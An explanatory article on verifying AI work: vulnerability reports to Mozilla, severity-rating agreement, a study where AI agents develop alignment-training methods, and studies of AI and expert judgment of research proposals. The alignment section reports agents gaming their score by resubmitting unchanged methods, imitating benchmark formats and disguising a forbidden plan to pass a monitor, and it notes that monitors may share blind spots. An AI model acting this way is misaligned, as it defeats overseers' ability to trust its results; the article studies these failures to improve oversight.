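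Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla, which recognized 22 security vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them as high severity. The 22 vulnerabilities equal about 20% of the number of reports, which is better than curl's rate but still modest. The small test cases included with the reports seem to have mattered more, because they let Mozilla's engineers reproduce problems quickly. Many of the remaining findings were also real bugs, though not dangerous.

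In April 2026 Anthropic reported how often security contractors agreed with its model Claude Mythos Preview about the severity of the security flaws it reported. The contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%, which leaves about four reports where the ratings differed by more than one level. The figures don't measure how many flaws the model missed.

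Here the company that ran the AI system paid for the checking. Maintainers received reports that a professional had already examined, but they still had to write and test the fixes. Fixing vulnerabilities had become slower than finding them. When Anthropic published the figures, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

### Training methods judged by measurement

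A report of a security flaw concerns one program and one input. But a claim that a training method makes a model more honest covers situations nobody has tried yet, so a checker has to test the model in a sample of situations and generalize from the results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten types of failure in small open models, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked in parallel on each type for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score.

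The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. Suppose a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. An ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't do well by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

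An agent that gets many attempts at the same tests may still find ways to raise the score without fixing the failure. The researchers tried to block several of them:

| What an agent might do | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Train the model on the test questions | Agents never see the questions, and a separate program scores the finished model |
| Fit the method to those particular benchmarks | A hidden benchmark, which the agents are never told about, tests the result |
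| Make the model safer by making it less capable | A method fails if the model becomes significantly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions |
| Borrow good answers from a stronger model | An AI monitor reads the code before training and rejects the method |
| Run something other than the method described | Another monitor compares the code with the write-up |
| Invent a justification afterward | The write-up is frozen before any results arrive |

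After each run, another AI monitor read the agents' work, including their reasoning, to look for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get the reviewer's approval. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

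The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor that confirmed the cases ran on the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots, a risk that also applies to AI critics that look for faults in answers. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

Chance can inflate the best score even if nobody cheats. The agents' best result for a failure was the highest of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would be expected to lie more than two and a half standard deviations above their true quality. The hidden benchmark helps because the agents could not tune their methods to it. On that benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

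The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made the benchmark slightly less independent. For the final test they used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations, and they did not use its results to select anything. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

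This is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behavior, but weaker evidence that the models would behave well in use, because the tests only approximate real situations. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade the answers, so part of the measurement is itself AI-generated. The researchers did not test whether the improvements persist after further training on other tasks.

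### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers implemented and scored them in the same way. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

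The comparison is uneven, as the paper acknowledges. The agents could see a score, change the method and try again, but the people submitted an idea and never saw its score. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. A person who could run 150 experiments might well have done better, though at a much higher price, since the people were paid $150 an hour and the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training.

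In a separate test, 30 new agent runs started from a human idea and another 30 chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This comparison is fairer because both groups could revise their methods, and it suggests that these agents did not need a person to point them toward a method. People had still chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks, which determined what counted as an improvement.

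On a later, harder problem, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, the model trained on this data scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent was trying to raise the model's score on a Petri audit, so the audit was no longer a separate final test.

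### Research proposals and expert opinion

Laboratories ask experienced researchers to judge whether an experiment is worth running, because no program can score that decision before the experiment is run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make such judgments, and also measured how much the researchers agreed with one another.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience read 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had roughly six minutes to assess each proposal alone and four more to discuss it.

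The study measured agreement by comparing one researcher's choice between two proposals with the choices of the two people in the other discussion pair. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not make researchers agree more with outsiders overall. Only the choices that people felt strongly about after talking (65 of the 353 comparisons) were clearly better than chance.

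For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would choose the proposal that researcher scored higher 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time when allowed to reason at length and 48% when not. The other models were close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing.

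Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but in a test of only 18 pairs.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. The models were released between late 2025 and mid-2026, but apart from Fable 5, the newer ones were not clearly better than the older ones. The scores therefore give little sign that this kind of judgment is improving as quickly as AI systems' mathematics, where a computer can check exactly whether a proof is correct.

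*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models often chose similar topics but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. One weakness of the comparison is that a field can neglect a good idea, though the experts gave their lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared.

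### When the experts disagree

The 77% in TASTE is a rate of agreement, and it does not show how often the researchers were right. The label for each pair is one confident person's preference. A rough calculation shows how the two are related. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability *p*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

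agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If researchers agree 77% of the time, the chance that one of them picks the better proposal (*p*) is about 87%. At the 53% agreement they showed before discussion, *p* is only about 62%, so a laboratory that followed one researcher's advice would pick the worse proposal about 38% of the time. Taking the majority view of three such researchers would raise accuracy only to about 68%. These estimates will be too high if researchers share a mistaken belief, because they will agree more often without being right.

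The models' scores are a little harder to interpret for the same reason. If the labels are right 87% of the time, even a perfect judge would match only 87% of them. The researchers had also talked to a colleague before finalizing their scores, whereas each model judged alone.

Baig and colleagues analyzed recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. The last column of this table adds what might resolve each kind of disagreement:

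| Reason for disagreement | Share | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misread the proposal, or both found it confusing | 23% | Reading it again, or a clearer text |
| Someone did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% | An experiment |
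| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | No test, only a decision about priorities |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unknown |

More than a third of the disagreements came from problems that a more careful process could reduce. Another 23% concerned facts that nobody had established yet. For those, a small pilot experiment would add some independent evidence, but another expert's opinion adds little because that expert is also predicting the result.

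Two people can accept every fact in a proposal and still disagree about how high a priority it is. In that case, an expert's approval reflects a preference, and there is no rate of detected errors to measure.

Laboratories can check how reliable an expert's opinion is before relying on it. They can have two people judge the same sample separately, record how confident each one is, and count how often they agree. In TASTE, agreement was highest when a confident researcher saw a large difference between two proposals. Researchers were least reliable on close choices, where a laboratory is most likely to want an expert's advice.
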